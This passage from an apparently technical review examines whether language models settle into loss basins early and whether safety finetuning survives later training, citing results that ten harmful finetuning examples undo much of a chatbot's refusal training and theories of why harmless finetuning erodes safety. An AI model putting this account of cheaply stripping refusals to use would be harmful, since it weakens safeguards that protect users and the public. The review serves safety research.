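- transforming one weight matrix inside a head and applying the inverse to its partner;
- reordering the ordinary neurons between attention layers and, in some designs, rescaling their values.

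Weight matching alone achieved little, and for a pair of one-billion-parameter Pythia models it raised the barrier slightly, from 4.60 to 4.75. Li and Shen therefore kept the reorderings it had found and trained the rotations and other continuous changes by gradient descent to reduce the loss on the line between the two models. They applied the changes to both models, whereas earlier methods had adjusted only one.

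| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after | Perplexity of the two models | Worst perplexity on the aligned line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71 and 65 | 82 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 18 and 18 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13 and 13 | 16 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 16 and 15 | 27 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 11 and 12 | 52 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a barrier of 0.18 multiplies it by about 1.2 and a barrier of 1.53 by about 4.6. Model size alone doesn't explain the remaining barrier. The two Pythia models in each pair were trained on nearly the same text, since one corpus is a deduplicated copy of the other. The Hugging Face models were trained on different corpora, which may be why their barrier is higher. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training all matter, but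 the pairs they compared don't separate these causes.

The barriers for Pythia are impressively low, but they probably overstate how well the alignment works. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on WikiText too. A tenth of the way along the line between the two 6.9-billion-parameter models, perplexity is 9.7, well below the 13 at either end. The alignment can't change what the original models do, but it seems to have tuned the networks between them to Wikipedia text. The loss at the midpoint is about 0.48 higher than the loss a tenth of the way along.

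Accuracy on other tests can drop substantially even when the loss barrier is low. A Pythia-1B model answered 83.9% of the science questions in the SciQ benchmark correctly, while the network interpolated between the aligned pair answered 64.4%. Without alignment the score was 35.5%, so alignment closed much of the gap but not all of it. Li and Shen think that more training of the alignment might close the rest. The concern that loss on general text may not reflect changes in refusals therefore applies to other abilities too.

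### Low barriers between different solutions

Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks may not need their neurons reordered before their weights are averaged. They averaged separately trained image classifiers without reordering, and the averages worked better the wider the networks were. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, the accuracy barrier was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points after reordering by weight matching. Reordering the neurons at random also did little harm.

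The loss barrier came close to zero only after they rescaled the averaged network's outputs, which changes its confidence but not the label it picks. Their explanation is that at a point a of the way between the networks, layer n outputs roughly

aⁿ × (first network's output at layer n) + (1 − a)ⁿ × (second network's output at layer n).

Each trained network uses only a few of the directions available in a wide layer, so its weights produce almost no output from the other network's signals. The averaged network therefore runs the two calculations side by side and behaves like an ensemble, combining both networks' predictions. If the networks are averaged in proportions a and 1 − a, their outputs after n layers are scaled by aⁿ and (1 − a)ⁿ. These factors shrink with depth, so the outputs need rescaling.

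The effect depends on the training settings, and large barriers came back when weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, was weak. Ito and colleagues tested only small image classifiers, so it isn't known whether language models are wide enough for the effect to appear. The unaligned barriers in the Pythia and OLMo pairs suggest that those models aren't wide enough.

This result supports the claim that separate runs can share a basin, but undermines the idea that they share one because they reached the same solution. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, went further by looking for reorderings that keep two networks from interfering with each other, rather than reorderings that make them similar. With VGG-11 at its usual width, the average of two networks reached 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above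 the 86.7% of the originals, while weight matching gave 80.4%.

They also combined networks that had learned different things, by adding their weights instead of averaging them. In one case, two ResNet-20s had each learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The combined network scored 83.3% on images from all ten, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two. Networks that recognise different objects can't be relabellings of one solution, yet their weights still worked when combined in a single network. A low barrier between a model that refuses harmful requests and one that doesn't might arise in a similar way, so it wouldn't show that the models share whatever produces the refusals.

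### Why sibling networks are a harder case

Unlike separately trained networks, siblings start with their neurons in the same order. This makes relabelling a less obvious explanation for the barriers between siblings, which are the barriers that matter for early commitment. Relabelling could still explain them, because neurons may take on their roles during early training, and in siblings that split before then, the same role could go to different neurons. Sharma and colleagues found that the reordering that best aligns two networks is least stable early in training, which fits this idea.

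To test this directly, Kwok and colleagues trained pairs of identical ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with the same data in the same order, but slightly changed one copy's weights near the start of training. This caused a large barrier between the two networks. They then tried to align the finished networks, first by weight matching and then by pairing neurons that respond alike to the same images. Neither method lowered the barriers. Since weight matching does lower barriers somewhat between networks with different starting weights, Kwok and colleagues argue that the networks in each pair probably computed different functions. Pairs with higher barriers also differed more in their internal representations, on a measure that ignores the order of the neurons.

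Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a good alignment doesn't prove that none exists. Li and Shen's work gives this caveat some support. For Pythia-160M, adjusting both models instead of one cut the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18. Li and Shen prove that this makes no new alignments possible, so it only made a good one easier to find. Kiss and colleagues' results also suggest that reordering would leave a large barrier between ResNet-20s of ordinary width, however good the search. For the transformers that Kwok and colleagues examined, weight matching produced no reordering, so the test provides little evidence about language models.

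Real functional differences still seem the more likely explanation for the ResNets, because the siblings began with matching neurons and the measure used to compare their representations doesn't depend on finding a good alignment. If so, small chance differences early in training can change both what a network learns and how its neurons are arranged.

### What relabelling implies about path dependence

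Even a perfect method for aligning two networks' neurons wouldn't show that finetuning can move a network between basins. A researcher relabels the neurons of a trained network in a single jump, whereas finetuning takes small steps that lower the loss on new data, and swapping neurons leaves that loss unchanged. In the two-neuron network, the straight path to the swapped version also passes through a network that outputs only zero. Even if finetuning did swap a chatbot's neurons this way, the chatbot would refuse exactly the same requests as before.

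The relabelling view weakens one argument for high path dependence. Aligning the two largest Pythia models removed about 95% of the measured barrier between them, so most of that barrier came from how their weights were arranged, at least for predicting Wikipedia text. The number of separate basins that training can reach is therefore a poor guide to the number of different behaviours it can produce. Like the splitting experiment, though, this comparison between runs does not show whether a single model keeps its early traits.

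This affects how researchers should test the narrower argument for early safety data, which is that such data helps determine a model's basin. If a model with early safety data and a model without it start from different random weights, a barrier between them is almost uninformative until someone has tried to align their neurons. A barrier between siblings that split just before the safety data would be better evidence, because their neurons start with the same labelling. Researchers would still need a control pair that split at the same step but saw the same kind of data, because training noise alone can separate siblings.

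## The case that safety can be removed without leaving the basin

Finetuning might remove a model's refusals without moving it out of its original basin. The model could learn to answer harmful requests while its loss on ordinary text stayed low all the way from the old weights to the new ones. The case for early safety training assumes that a model which stays in its basin keeps its behaviour, and that may be wrong. If finetuning usually works this way, early commitment to a basin might protect a model's general abilities but do little for its safety.

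### How quickly refusals disappear

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, two chatbots that already refused most harmful requests. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with answers, so training on them counts as ordinary finetuning.

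| Finetuning data | Harmfulness rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate, Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model, which Qi and colleagues kept in place for the tests. One pass through Alpaca made GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly six times as likely to give a fully harmful answer. (Chen and colleagues quote this rise as a result for Llama-2-7B, but it belongs to GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

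Harmful examples did far more damage, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo ten of them worked almost as well as a hundred. The ten-example run on Llama took five gradient steps. The optimiser limits how far each weight moves in one step to roughly the learning rate, here 0.00005, so few weights can have moved by much more than 0.00025. Developers train models to refuse using thousands to millions of examples, and this tiny change to the weights undid much of that training.

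Small amounts of data could also help preserve safety. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals into the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate reached 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Refusals helped less in fine-tuning on Alpaca, where adding 1,000 of them lowered the rate from 31.8% to 22.1%.

The researchers infer from the ten-example result that safety training makes fairly superficial changes to a model. They didn't test the networks between the original and finetuned weights, so their experiments measure how durable safety is but don't show whether the models changed basins. A change of basin seems unlikely in the five-step run because the weights moved so little.

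### Random, worst-case and finetuning directions

Trained language models usually tolerate small changes to their weights, so it is surprising that such a short run can remove refusals. Chen and colleagues explain it by the direction of the change. They took the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, moved the weights W along a direction δ, and recorded each model's scores at

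W + αδ

for larger and larger values of α. The scores covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The safety score is the share of harmful requests in a benchmark called AdvBench that the model handles safely.

For a random direction, each entry of δ comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so α is the typical size of the change to a single weight. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score stayed perfect up to an α of 0.001, and its general knowledge and mathematics scores didn't change up to 0.0015. Its coding score had fallen from 0.88 to 0.45 when α was 0.005 and reached zero at 0.006.

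One random direction might be unusual, so they also drew 100,000 random samples. They concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score exactly unchanged at a scale of 0.01, and over 65% do at 0.02. These scales don't fit well with the others, because the model had already lost all its coding ability by 0.006 and its safety score had stayed exactly the same only up to 0.001. The 90% estimate is good evidence that the plateau exists in most directions, but weak evidence of its width.

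The width also varies between models. In Llama and Qwen, the safety plateau is about as wide as the one for general abilities, while the coding plateau is narrower. In Mistral the safety plateau is much narrower, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this model would lose its safety more easily in later training. They did not test this prediction on Mistral, since they ran their finetuning comparison only on Qwen2.5-7B. Within Qwen2.5, larger models have wider plateaus. The 0.5-billion-parameter version has hardly any plateau, and the 32-billion version has one nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's.

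They then used gradient steps to search for the direction that raised the loss most, keeping δ the same length as a random one. Every ability of every model collapsed at the smallest scale they tested. A space with billions of dimensions can contain a few very harmful directions among many harmless ones. Researchers give a similar explanation for adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier misread them.

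Finetuning moves a model in one particular direction, which could resemble either extreme. To find out, Chen and colleagues drew a line from Qwen2.5-7B's original weights through the weights of three finetuned versions:

- The developers' own long-context version, trained on data similar to the original, gave a plateau much like the random one.
- One pass through Alpaca gave a narrower and sharper plateau.
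- Ten steps on harmful examples gave a line on which safety collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

In the last case, the model had learned to begin its answers by agreeing to the request. The results were similar for training on code with hidden security flaws, which earlier research had found makes models behave badly in unrelated conversations. The safety plateau was much narrower along the direction of that training than along the direction of training on secure code, but the plateaus for general knowledge were about equally wide.

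### Why a flat score is different from a flat loss

These plateaus are capability basins, so they appear in pass-or-fail scores but not in likelihood. Suppose a model gives refusal a probability of 0.9 and compliance 0.1, and always picks the likelier option. If noise in the weights lowers the probability of refusal to 0.6, the model still refuses and its score doesn't change. But the loss on that refusal, which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, has risen from 0.11 to 0.51. At a probability of 0.49, the model switches to compliance and the score drops suddenly, although the loss has risen only to 0.71.

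Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold does not fully explain the plateaus. In one test, they added noise to the weights and asked the noisy copies for help hacking a government database. Every copy refused, but the wording varied, so the noise was large enough to change individual words. However, the refusals they print all begin with the same apology, so the noise may have changed less important word choices without pushing the choice between refusing and complying across its threshold.

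A model's refusals can therefore weaken steadily while its safety score stays flat. Two models with perfect scores may differ in how close they are to complying, and the closer one would presumably need less finetuning to comply.

### How far finetuning moves the weights

Chen and colleagues also measured the distance between models, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. For a model with 7 billion weights, adding random noise at a scale of 0.003 moves it a distance of about 251 (0.003 × √7,000,000,000). They take this as the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's capability basin.

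| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 0.071 |
| Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Official long-context version | 152 |
| Radius of the capability basin | 251 |

They see the short distances as support for their view that ordinary finetuning stays inside the capability basin and so preserves what the model can do. But the run on harmful examples, which attacked safety most directly, covered the shortest distance, about 1/3,500 of the radius. Staying inside the radius can't protect refusals, since the radius describes only random changes.

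The plots show which abilities fail first in each direction, but they are too coarse to show how much safety the model had lost after its ten steps. To compare directions fairly, Chen and colleagues stretched each finetuning change to the length of a random one, so the curves extend far beyond the finetuned models. The figures from Qi and colleagues are better evidence of how much safety is lost, though they come from different models.

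Chen and colleagues do prove a limit on the damage that any finetuning can cause, including finetuning on harmful data. It applies to a model that runs with random noise of scale σ in its weights. If this noisy model handles a share p of requests safely, and finetuning then moves the weights by a distance D, the share it handles safely afterwards is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For Qwen2.5-7B they use p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. A distance of 0.01 then lowers the guaranteed share to about 2%, and even the run on harmful examples moved seven times as far. The guarantee covers almost no finetuning that anyone would carry out.

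A wider plateau would strengthen it, so they pretrained a small GPT-2 model with random noise in its weights. When they finetuned this model on Alpaca, its loss on the pretraining text rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model pretrained in the usual way. They also found that the plateau widened as pretraining went on, although they cite other work in which very long pretraining made models less robust to noise. The GPT-2 result is mildly encouraging for early safety training, since a change to pretraining reduced later forgetting. But they measured loss on general text and did not test refusals.

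The three finetuning lines are also relevant to loss basins, because researchers look for a loss barrier along the same kind of straight line between two sets of weights. On the line towards the model trained on harmful examples, general abilities held up while safety fell. The curves show scores rather than loss, so they don't establish that the two models have linear mode connectivity. But they are consistent with the view that a model can lose its refusals without its loss on other text rising.

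Measuring the barrier on harmful requests might not reveal the loss of refusals either. The rate of unsafe answers can rise steadily from the safe model to the unsafe one without peaking in between, and that counts as no barrier when researchers measure the barrier as the height above a straight line between the two models' rates.

### How harmless training can reach sensitive directions

Harmful examples target refusals directly, so it isn't surprising that they push the weights in a direction that damages safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of how finetuning on harmless data like Alpaca, which doesn't target refusals, also damages safety.

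The argument starts from evidence that safety depends on a small part of a model. In an earlier experiment, deleting a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while deleting a random 3% had a negligible effect. If d of a model's n directions matter for safety, on average only d/n of a random change's squared length lies in those directions. With 1,000 such directions out of a billion, that is one part in a million, so harmless finetuning should barely move the model along them.

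The theory measures sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, F, which describes how strongly a small change in the weights alters the probabilities that a model gives to its answers. For a small change Δ, the loss of alignment is roughly

½ ΔᵀFΔ.

Springer and colleagues then assume that F is large in only a few directions, that the first finetuning step has almost no component in those directions, and that the curvature of the finetuning loss turns the gradient towards them as training proceeds. They call these assumptions the Alignment Instability Condition.

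An invented model with two weights shows how finetuning on a new task can damage refusals. One weight, x, affects the new task, and the other, y, affects refusals. Both start at zero, and the finetuning loss is −x − 0.1xy. At the start, changing y doesn't affect this loss, so the first step changes only x. Once x has grown, raising y also lowers the loss, so y begins to grow. After training for a time t, x is about t and y is about 0.05t². If the damage to refusals is 50y², it is about 0.125t⁴, so training for twice as long does about 16 times the damage.

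Springer and colleagues prove more generally that the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time during early finetuning. If the first step already points partly into the sensitive directions, the damage begins at once and grows with the square of training time. The theory also implies that removing the sensitive part of the first update isn't enough, because later updates will turn back towards the sensitive directions. A defence would have to keep recalculating what those directions are.

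Finetuning can remove safety without crossing a loss barrier. In the two-weight model, the finetuning loss falls all along the straight line from the starting point to the end, and the damage to refusals rises throughout. The theory can also explain why safety seems to fail suddenly. It describes probabilities, which change smoothly, but a refusal rate can stay level until compliance becomes more likely than refusal.

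The proof depends on idealised conditions. Before finetuning, the model must match the ideal behaviour exactly, although Springer and colleagues say a weaker condition would do. The loss must be smooth, the changes must be small, and training must follow the gradient continuously, without the noise of real batches. The result holds only for some early period of unspecified length. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the gradient turns. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as inevitable, but it is inevitable only where this assumption holds, and they found the turning too computationally demanding to calculate.

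Their experiments test other parts of the theory. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, they confirmed that F is large in only a few directions. They then finetuned both models on several datasets and had another model rate their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. Some runs trained all the weights, while others used LoRA, which saves memory by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged.

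| Finetuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The mathematics problems did much more damage to Qwen than to Llama. With LoRA, neither the summaries nor the mathematics problems did Llama any measurable harm, which is hard to square with the claim by Springer and colleagues that all finetuning increases harmfulness. (They class the medical advice as only "seemingly benign", and few people would call it harmless.)

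They also calculated how much of the total weight change from each run lay in the sensitive directions. In the runs that trained all the weights, this overlap was generally larger for the datasets that did more damage, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. Because the calculation uses only the total change after training, it can't show whether the overlap was there from the first step or developed later, and it doesn't test the fourth-power law. The theory plausibly explains how harmless training could damage safety, but its distinctive part is still untested.

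### Whether connected networks work the same way

A supporter of early safety training could accept all this and fall back on the narrower premise that staying in a basin preserves only a model's deeper mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues give the most precise definition of a shared mechanism. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave the performance of both unchanged. For example, a network that recognises objects by shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on a box in the corner of the image, because moving the box harms only the second network's performance.

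Their experiments with boxes show that much of a mechanism can survive harmless finetuning. A network finetuned on box-free images at a small learning rate could recognise the objects themselves. Yet when the researchers kept the box and randomly replaced the rest of the picture, 90.1% of the network's answers still matched the class that the box indicated. In a CIFAR-100 version, where the box's colour and position together indicated one of 100 classes, the figure was 93.6%.

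The habit didn't survive when every original image had contained a box. In that case, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and changed how the network worked. The network had learned to ignore the objects completely, so it had nothing useful to carry over to images without boxes.

Lubana and colleagues also tested a version of their habit-removal method that left out the push across a barrier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with randomly placed boxes fell only from 73.4% to 69.3%, still far above the 17.5% that followed ordinary finetuning. On CIFAR-100 it fell further, from 36.4% to 17.5%. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that training aimed directly at a habit can remove most of it without a deliberate push out of the basin, although a barrier may have formed anyway. Adversarial finetuning also aims at one particular behaviour.

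These experiments support the conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms, whereas the argument for early safety needs the converse. Lubana and colleagues point to linear models as exceptions to the converse. Suppose a model predicts

y = w₁ × shape + w₂ × box,

and shape and box both equal y throughout the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the shape and the weights (0, 1) use only the box. Every mixture of the two, such as (0.5, 0.5), also predicts perfectly, so there is no barrier. If someone moves the box, the two models give different answers.

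The theorem in the same paper is closer to what early safety needs, although Lubana and colleagues present it as support for their conjecture. It covers a simplified network with one hidden layer and features of varying complexity, where a more complex feature needs more thresholds to separate the classes. If two networks rely on features of different complexity, no reordering of neurons can give them linear mode connectivity. The proof works in three steps:

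1. If the loss is zero all along the line between two networks, their predictions on the training data can't change along it.
2. This forces each neuron in one network to switch on for exactly the same inputs as its partner in the other.
3. Networks that use features of different complexity need neurons that switch on for different inputs, so no such line can exist.

In this setting, then, two networks with no loss barrier between them must rely on features of equal complexity, though not necessarily the same features. That requirement probably wouldn't protect refusals, because refusing a request may be about as complex as answering it. The theorem also assumes that both networks fit their training data perfectly, which language models don't do in pretraining.

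### Different behaviour between basins and within them

The best evidence from language models that basins matter for behaviour comes from finetuned copies of BERT. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) first described 100 copies finetuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary sentence pairs.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* found that a model's basin predicted how it handled misleading sentences much better than the sharpness of the loss around it did. Sharpness, like the width of a capability basin, describes only one model's surroundings, so this result is a reason to distinguish the two kinds of basin. In a grammar task, models in different basins also differed in how well they judged unfamiliar constructions.

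The same experiments show that a model's basin helps predict its behaviour but doesn't determine it. Among the models that relied more on sentence structure, those near the edge of the group behaved a little more like the group that relied on shared words. The researchers also tested the networks on the straight lines between pairs of models in that second group. Away from the endpoints, the loss on misleading sentences was significantly lower, though accuracy didn't always improve. The basin therefore contained networks with lower loss on these sentences than the ones training had found.

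*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) examined where the two groups of BERT models differ. The researchers joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, and also compared the models' internal representations directly. Both methods showed that the groups processed sentences similarly in the early layers and differed mainly in the later layers, in how they used the result.

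Refusals may fail at a similar point. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), ordinary finetuning leaves a model's internal representation of safety intact but disrupts the late layers that turn it into a refusal. Like Springer and colleagues, the paper reports that safety can collapse even when no training examples directly conflict with it. But the two accounts differ on curvature. Springer and colleagues trace the fragility to sharp curvature that exists before finetuning starts. In the newer paper's measurements, safety training makes the model less sensitive than the baseline, and finetuning then concentrates the sensitivity in the late layers.

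The comparison with BERT is limited because a loss barrier separated the two groups of BERT models. A change in the later layers can evidently take a model out of its basin, but it isn't clear whether losing refusals does. If it doesn't, a model could stay in its basin, still recognise that a request is dangerous, and answer it anyway. Early safety data might then give a model a lasting ability to recognise harm, which could make refusals quicker to restore without making them harder to remove.

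## Whether language models settle into a basin early

The first premise in the case for early safety training is that language models commit to a basin early in pretraining. Some researchers already lean on this idea. *Task Vector Descent* (2026), which concerns merging finetuned language models, cites the image-classifier results of Frankle and colleagues as one reason to expect averaged weights to work. Direct tests on language models are scarce, though, and the experiments that come closest measure three different things:

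- *commitment during pretraining*, or whether siblings that split partway through pretraining finish in the same basin;
- *consistency between finetunes*, or whether copies of one pretrained model end in the same basin after separate finetuning;
- *resistance to forgetting*, or how much of a model's pretrained ability survives finetuning.

Only evidence about whether a model settles into a basin during pretraining bears directly on the premise that early pretraining fixes the basin. Settling into a basin during pretraining, sharing a basin after finetuning, and retaining what was learned earlier can each occur without the others. For example, two finetuned copies could share a basin and both have forgotten the same things. None of the experiments below measured refusals.

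### Changing a single weight

The barriers that Frankle and colleagues measured depend on both how sensitive a network is and how much noise there is in training after the split. Kwok and colleagues removed that noise by training both copies on identical batches. As in their alignment test, they slightly changed one copy's weights, but here they varied the step at which they made the change. Without the change, the two copies finish training identical, so any barrier between them must come from the change. It was either random noise or one extra gradient step on a separate batch, scaled to a chosen fraction of the size of the network's starting weights.

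For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a barrier, even though the change was smaller than the random errors that ordinary hardware introduces. The same small changes caused much lower barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training (step 125 of 25,000), while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. Halfway through training, only a change about 10% as large as the starting weights still produced a barrier.

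Frankle and colleagues found that a ResNet-20 settles into a basin later, at 3% of training. The two results are compatible because a single nudge disturbs training less than a completely different data order does. Kwok and colleagues tested both and confirmed that the single nudge gives lower loss barriers.

They also found that the direction of the change mattered little at the start but mattered later. A network that has become stable to data order may therefore still be unstable to changes in other directions, including one chosen for adversarial finetuning.

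The 0.5% figure probably doesn't apply to language models. A longer learning-rate warm-up and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, although combining them didn't remove the barrier at the start. Adam, the type of optimiser normally used to train language models, made the ResNet less stable.

### Splitting language models during pretraining

The closest equivalent to a splitting experiment on language models comes from research on more efficient training. *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained a single "seed" model for part of the total steps, then trained eight copies of it separately, each on one kind of text, such as web pages or US court opinions, and averaged the copies' weights.

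The copies evidently need some shared training for averaging to work. Without the seed phase, they shared only their random starting weights, and the averaged model had a perplexity in the thousands, which makes it useless. This matches what Frankle and colleagues found for most of their image classifiers.

It is harder to say how much shared training the copies need. On kinds of text that none of the copies had trained on, the average of the 125-million-parameter copies did best when about 60% of the training was shared. For the 350-million-parameter copies, the best share was about 40%. A smaller share was enough on the kinds of text that the copies had trained on. The 60% and 40% points come far later in training than the 3% for ResNet-20, but they don't mark when a model settles into a basin. The total number of steps was fixed, so more shared training left less time for the copies to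 specialise, and the best share is a compromise between shared training and specialisation. The copies also trained on different data, unlike Frankle's siblings.

The way the copies were averaged matters too. These are the perplexities on the training domains when half of the training was shared:

| Model size | One ordinary model | Copy best matched to the text | Equal average of all copies | Average weighted by relevance |
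|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 19.9 | 18.0 | 47.4 | 18.0 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 15.3 | 19.9 | 15.1 |
| 750 million | 14.7 | 14.1 | 19.0 | 13.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 14.2 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 13.4 |

The weighted average beat an ordinary model at every size, but this may not show that the copies share a basin. The weights are largest for whichever copy best suits the text, so the averaged model probably sits close to that copy, where the loss would be low even if there were a barrier further along the line. The equal average is a harder test, and it did worse than an ordinary model at every size. Its perplexity was still far below the thousands, so half a run of shared training clearly brings the copies much closer to a common basin. It is unclear whether they are fully inside one, because the comparison doesn't measure the loss barrier between them.

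Equal averaging also worked better in the larger models. Larger models might settle into a basin sooner, but these copies also had much less time to drift apart. The 1.3-billion-parameter copies trained for only 6,000 steps after the split, compared with 40,000 for the 125-million-parameter copies.

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) disturbs a language model during pretraining, as Kwok and colleagues did earlier with image classifiers. A change of size 0.00001 at step 2,000 altered 28 of the model's 200 answers on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. Accuracy stayed at 56.0%, so 14 answers must have gone from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of the answers.

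This looks a lot like the early drop in sensitivity in ResNets, and it's the best sign so far that language models have a similar one. But 56% is only a little better than guessing, so the model's preferences on many of these questions may have been weak enough for a small change to flip. The paper's sensitivity score tracks how far the weights, the updates and the optimiser's internal state move apart, so it doesn't measure a barrier. The score also varied sevenfold while the loss fell smoothly. Sensitivity was concentrated in short windows that recurred across random seeds and model sizes, so low sensitivity at one checkpoint doesn't prove that the model has settled permanently.

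### Whether separate finetunes agree

There is more evidence about finetuning. Robert Kirk collected much of the early evidence in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post he says took about two hours to write. He claims that the closer a model's pretraining gets to convergence, the point where more training stops helping, the more alike its finetuned copies will be.

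Kirk mainly compares BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for much longer on more data. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* found that separate finetunes of BERT often land in different basins, but an appendix reports that finetunes of RoBERTa don't. Other researchers had also successfully averaged finetuned RoBERTa models. Finetunes of T5, another model with long pretraining, were connected too. In contrast, an OpenAI team training models to judge summaries had to try three to ten random seeds and keep the best, which suggests that the seeds mattered. Kirk guesses that the team's base model was far from convergence.

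The proposed mechanism is that finetuning can combine a model's existing features in many ways that work equally well on the training data. After long pretraining, one set of features is clearly the most useful, so every finetuning run uses it. The model is then deeper in a loss basin that also suits the new task.

Kirk's evidence on T5 comes from Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*. They finetuned pairs of T5 models and tested 24 evenly spaced mixtures of each pair's weights. Performance dropped little between models that differed in data order or trained on separate halves of the same dataset. But it dropped between some pairs when the researchers trained only small added modules, called adapters, from different random starting values.

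Qin and colleagues also retrained RoBERTa from scratch, then finetuned two copies of each of several checkpoints on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The two copies differed in the random starting values of the new output layer and in the small random noise added to the pretrained weights. Connectivity improved as pretraining went on, and for checkpoints past 6,250 steps, performance did not drop between the copies. At 2,048 pieces of text per step, 6,250 steps used about 12.8 million pieces, while BERT's pretraining used 256 million. Qin and colleagues therefore say that good connectivity arrives after about 5% of BERT's compute.

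That 5% is a share of another model's budget, so it doesn't mark when RoBERTa settles into a basin. For RoBERTa, 6,250 steps is about a tenth of the way to the 60,000-step checkpoint that Qin and colleagues also tested. More importantly, the copies were finetuned on MNLI after they split, rather than pretrained further. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether two copies that split at step 6,250 and then finished pretraining separately would share a basin, which is the claim in the first premise.

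Kirk finds the paper less convincing than the others because, as he reads it, each experiment trained only a single pair. Qin and colleagues write that they ran every experiment three times with different seeds, but they set no threshold for what counts as a performance drop because they consider their results clear enough without one.

Kwok and colleagues have since tested much longer pretraining and got the opposite result. They took public checkpoints of MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. They finetuned pairs of copies of each checkpoint on five language tasks, slightly changing one copy's weights during finetuning. The 2-million-step checkpoint gave the largest barriers on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The other three tasks showed no consistent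 gain from longer pretraining.

They repeated the test with OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, finetuning it on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The checkpoints had been trained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Again, later checkpoints led to higher barriers.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that very long pretraining overfits a model to its pretraining data and makes it brittle. They note that before finetuning, the last MultiBERT checkpoint was less accurate on QNLI and RTE than the two earlier ones. This is weak evidence, because all these accuracies were between 44% and 54%, and guessing gives about 50%. After finetuning, the last checkpoint was the most accurate on both tasks. The barriers are better evidence, though they are averages over only two runs.

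Kirk's predictions were partly right. Consistency improves early in pretraining, as the RoBERTa checkpoints show, but it doesn't keep improving, at least in MultiBERT and OLMo-1B. Kirk also expected finetuning to be path dependent in the large models of the time, because they trained on their data only once. The OLMo barriers are consistent with this prediction but are evidence against Kirk's reason for it, since the barriers grew with more pretraining.

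His most specific prediction was that Chinchilla or LLaMA, which are smaller models trained on more data, would finetune more consistently than GPT-3 or PaLM. None of these experiments compares those models. By its last checkpoint, OLMo-1B had been trained on 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 20 in the Chinchilla recipe. If more data per parameter were all that mattered, OLMo-1B should have finetuned very consistently.

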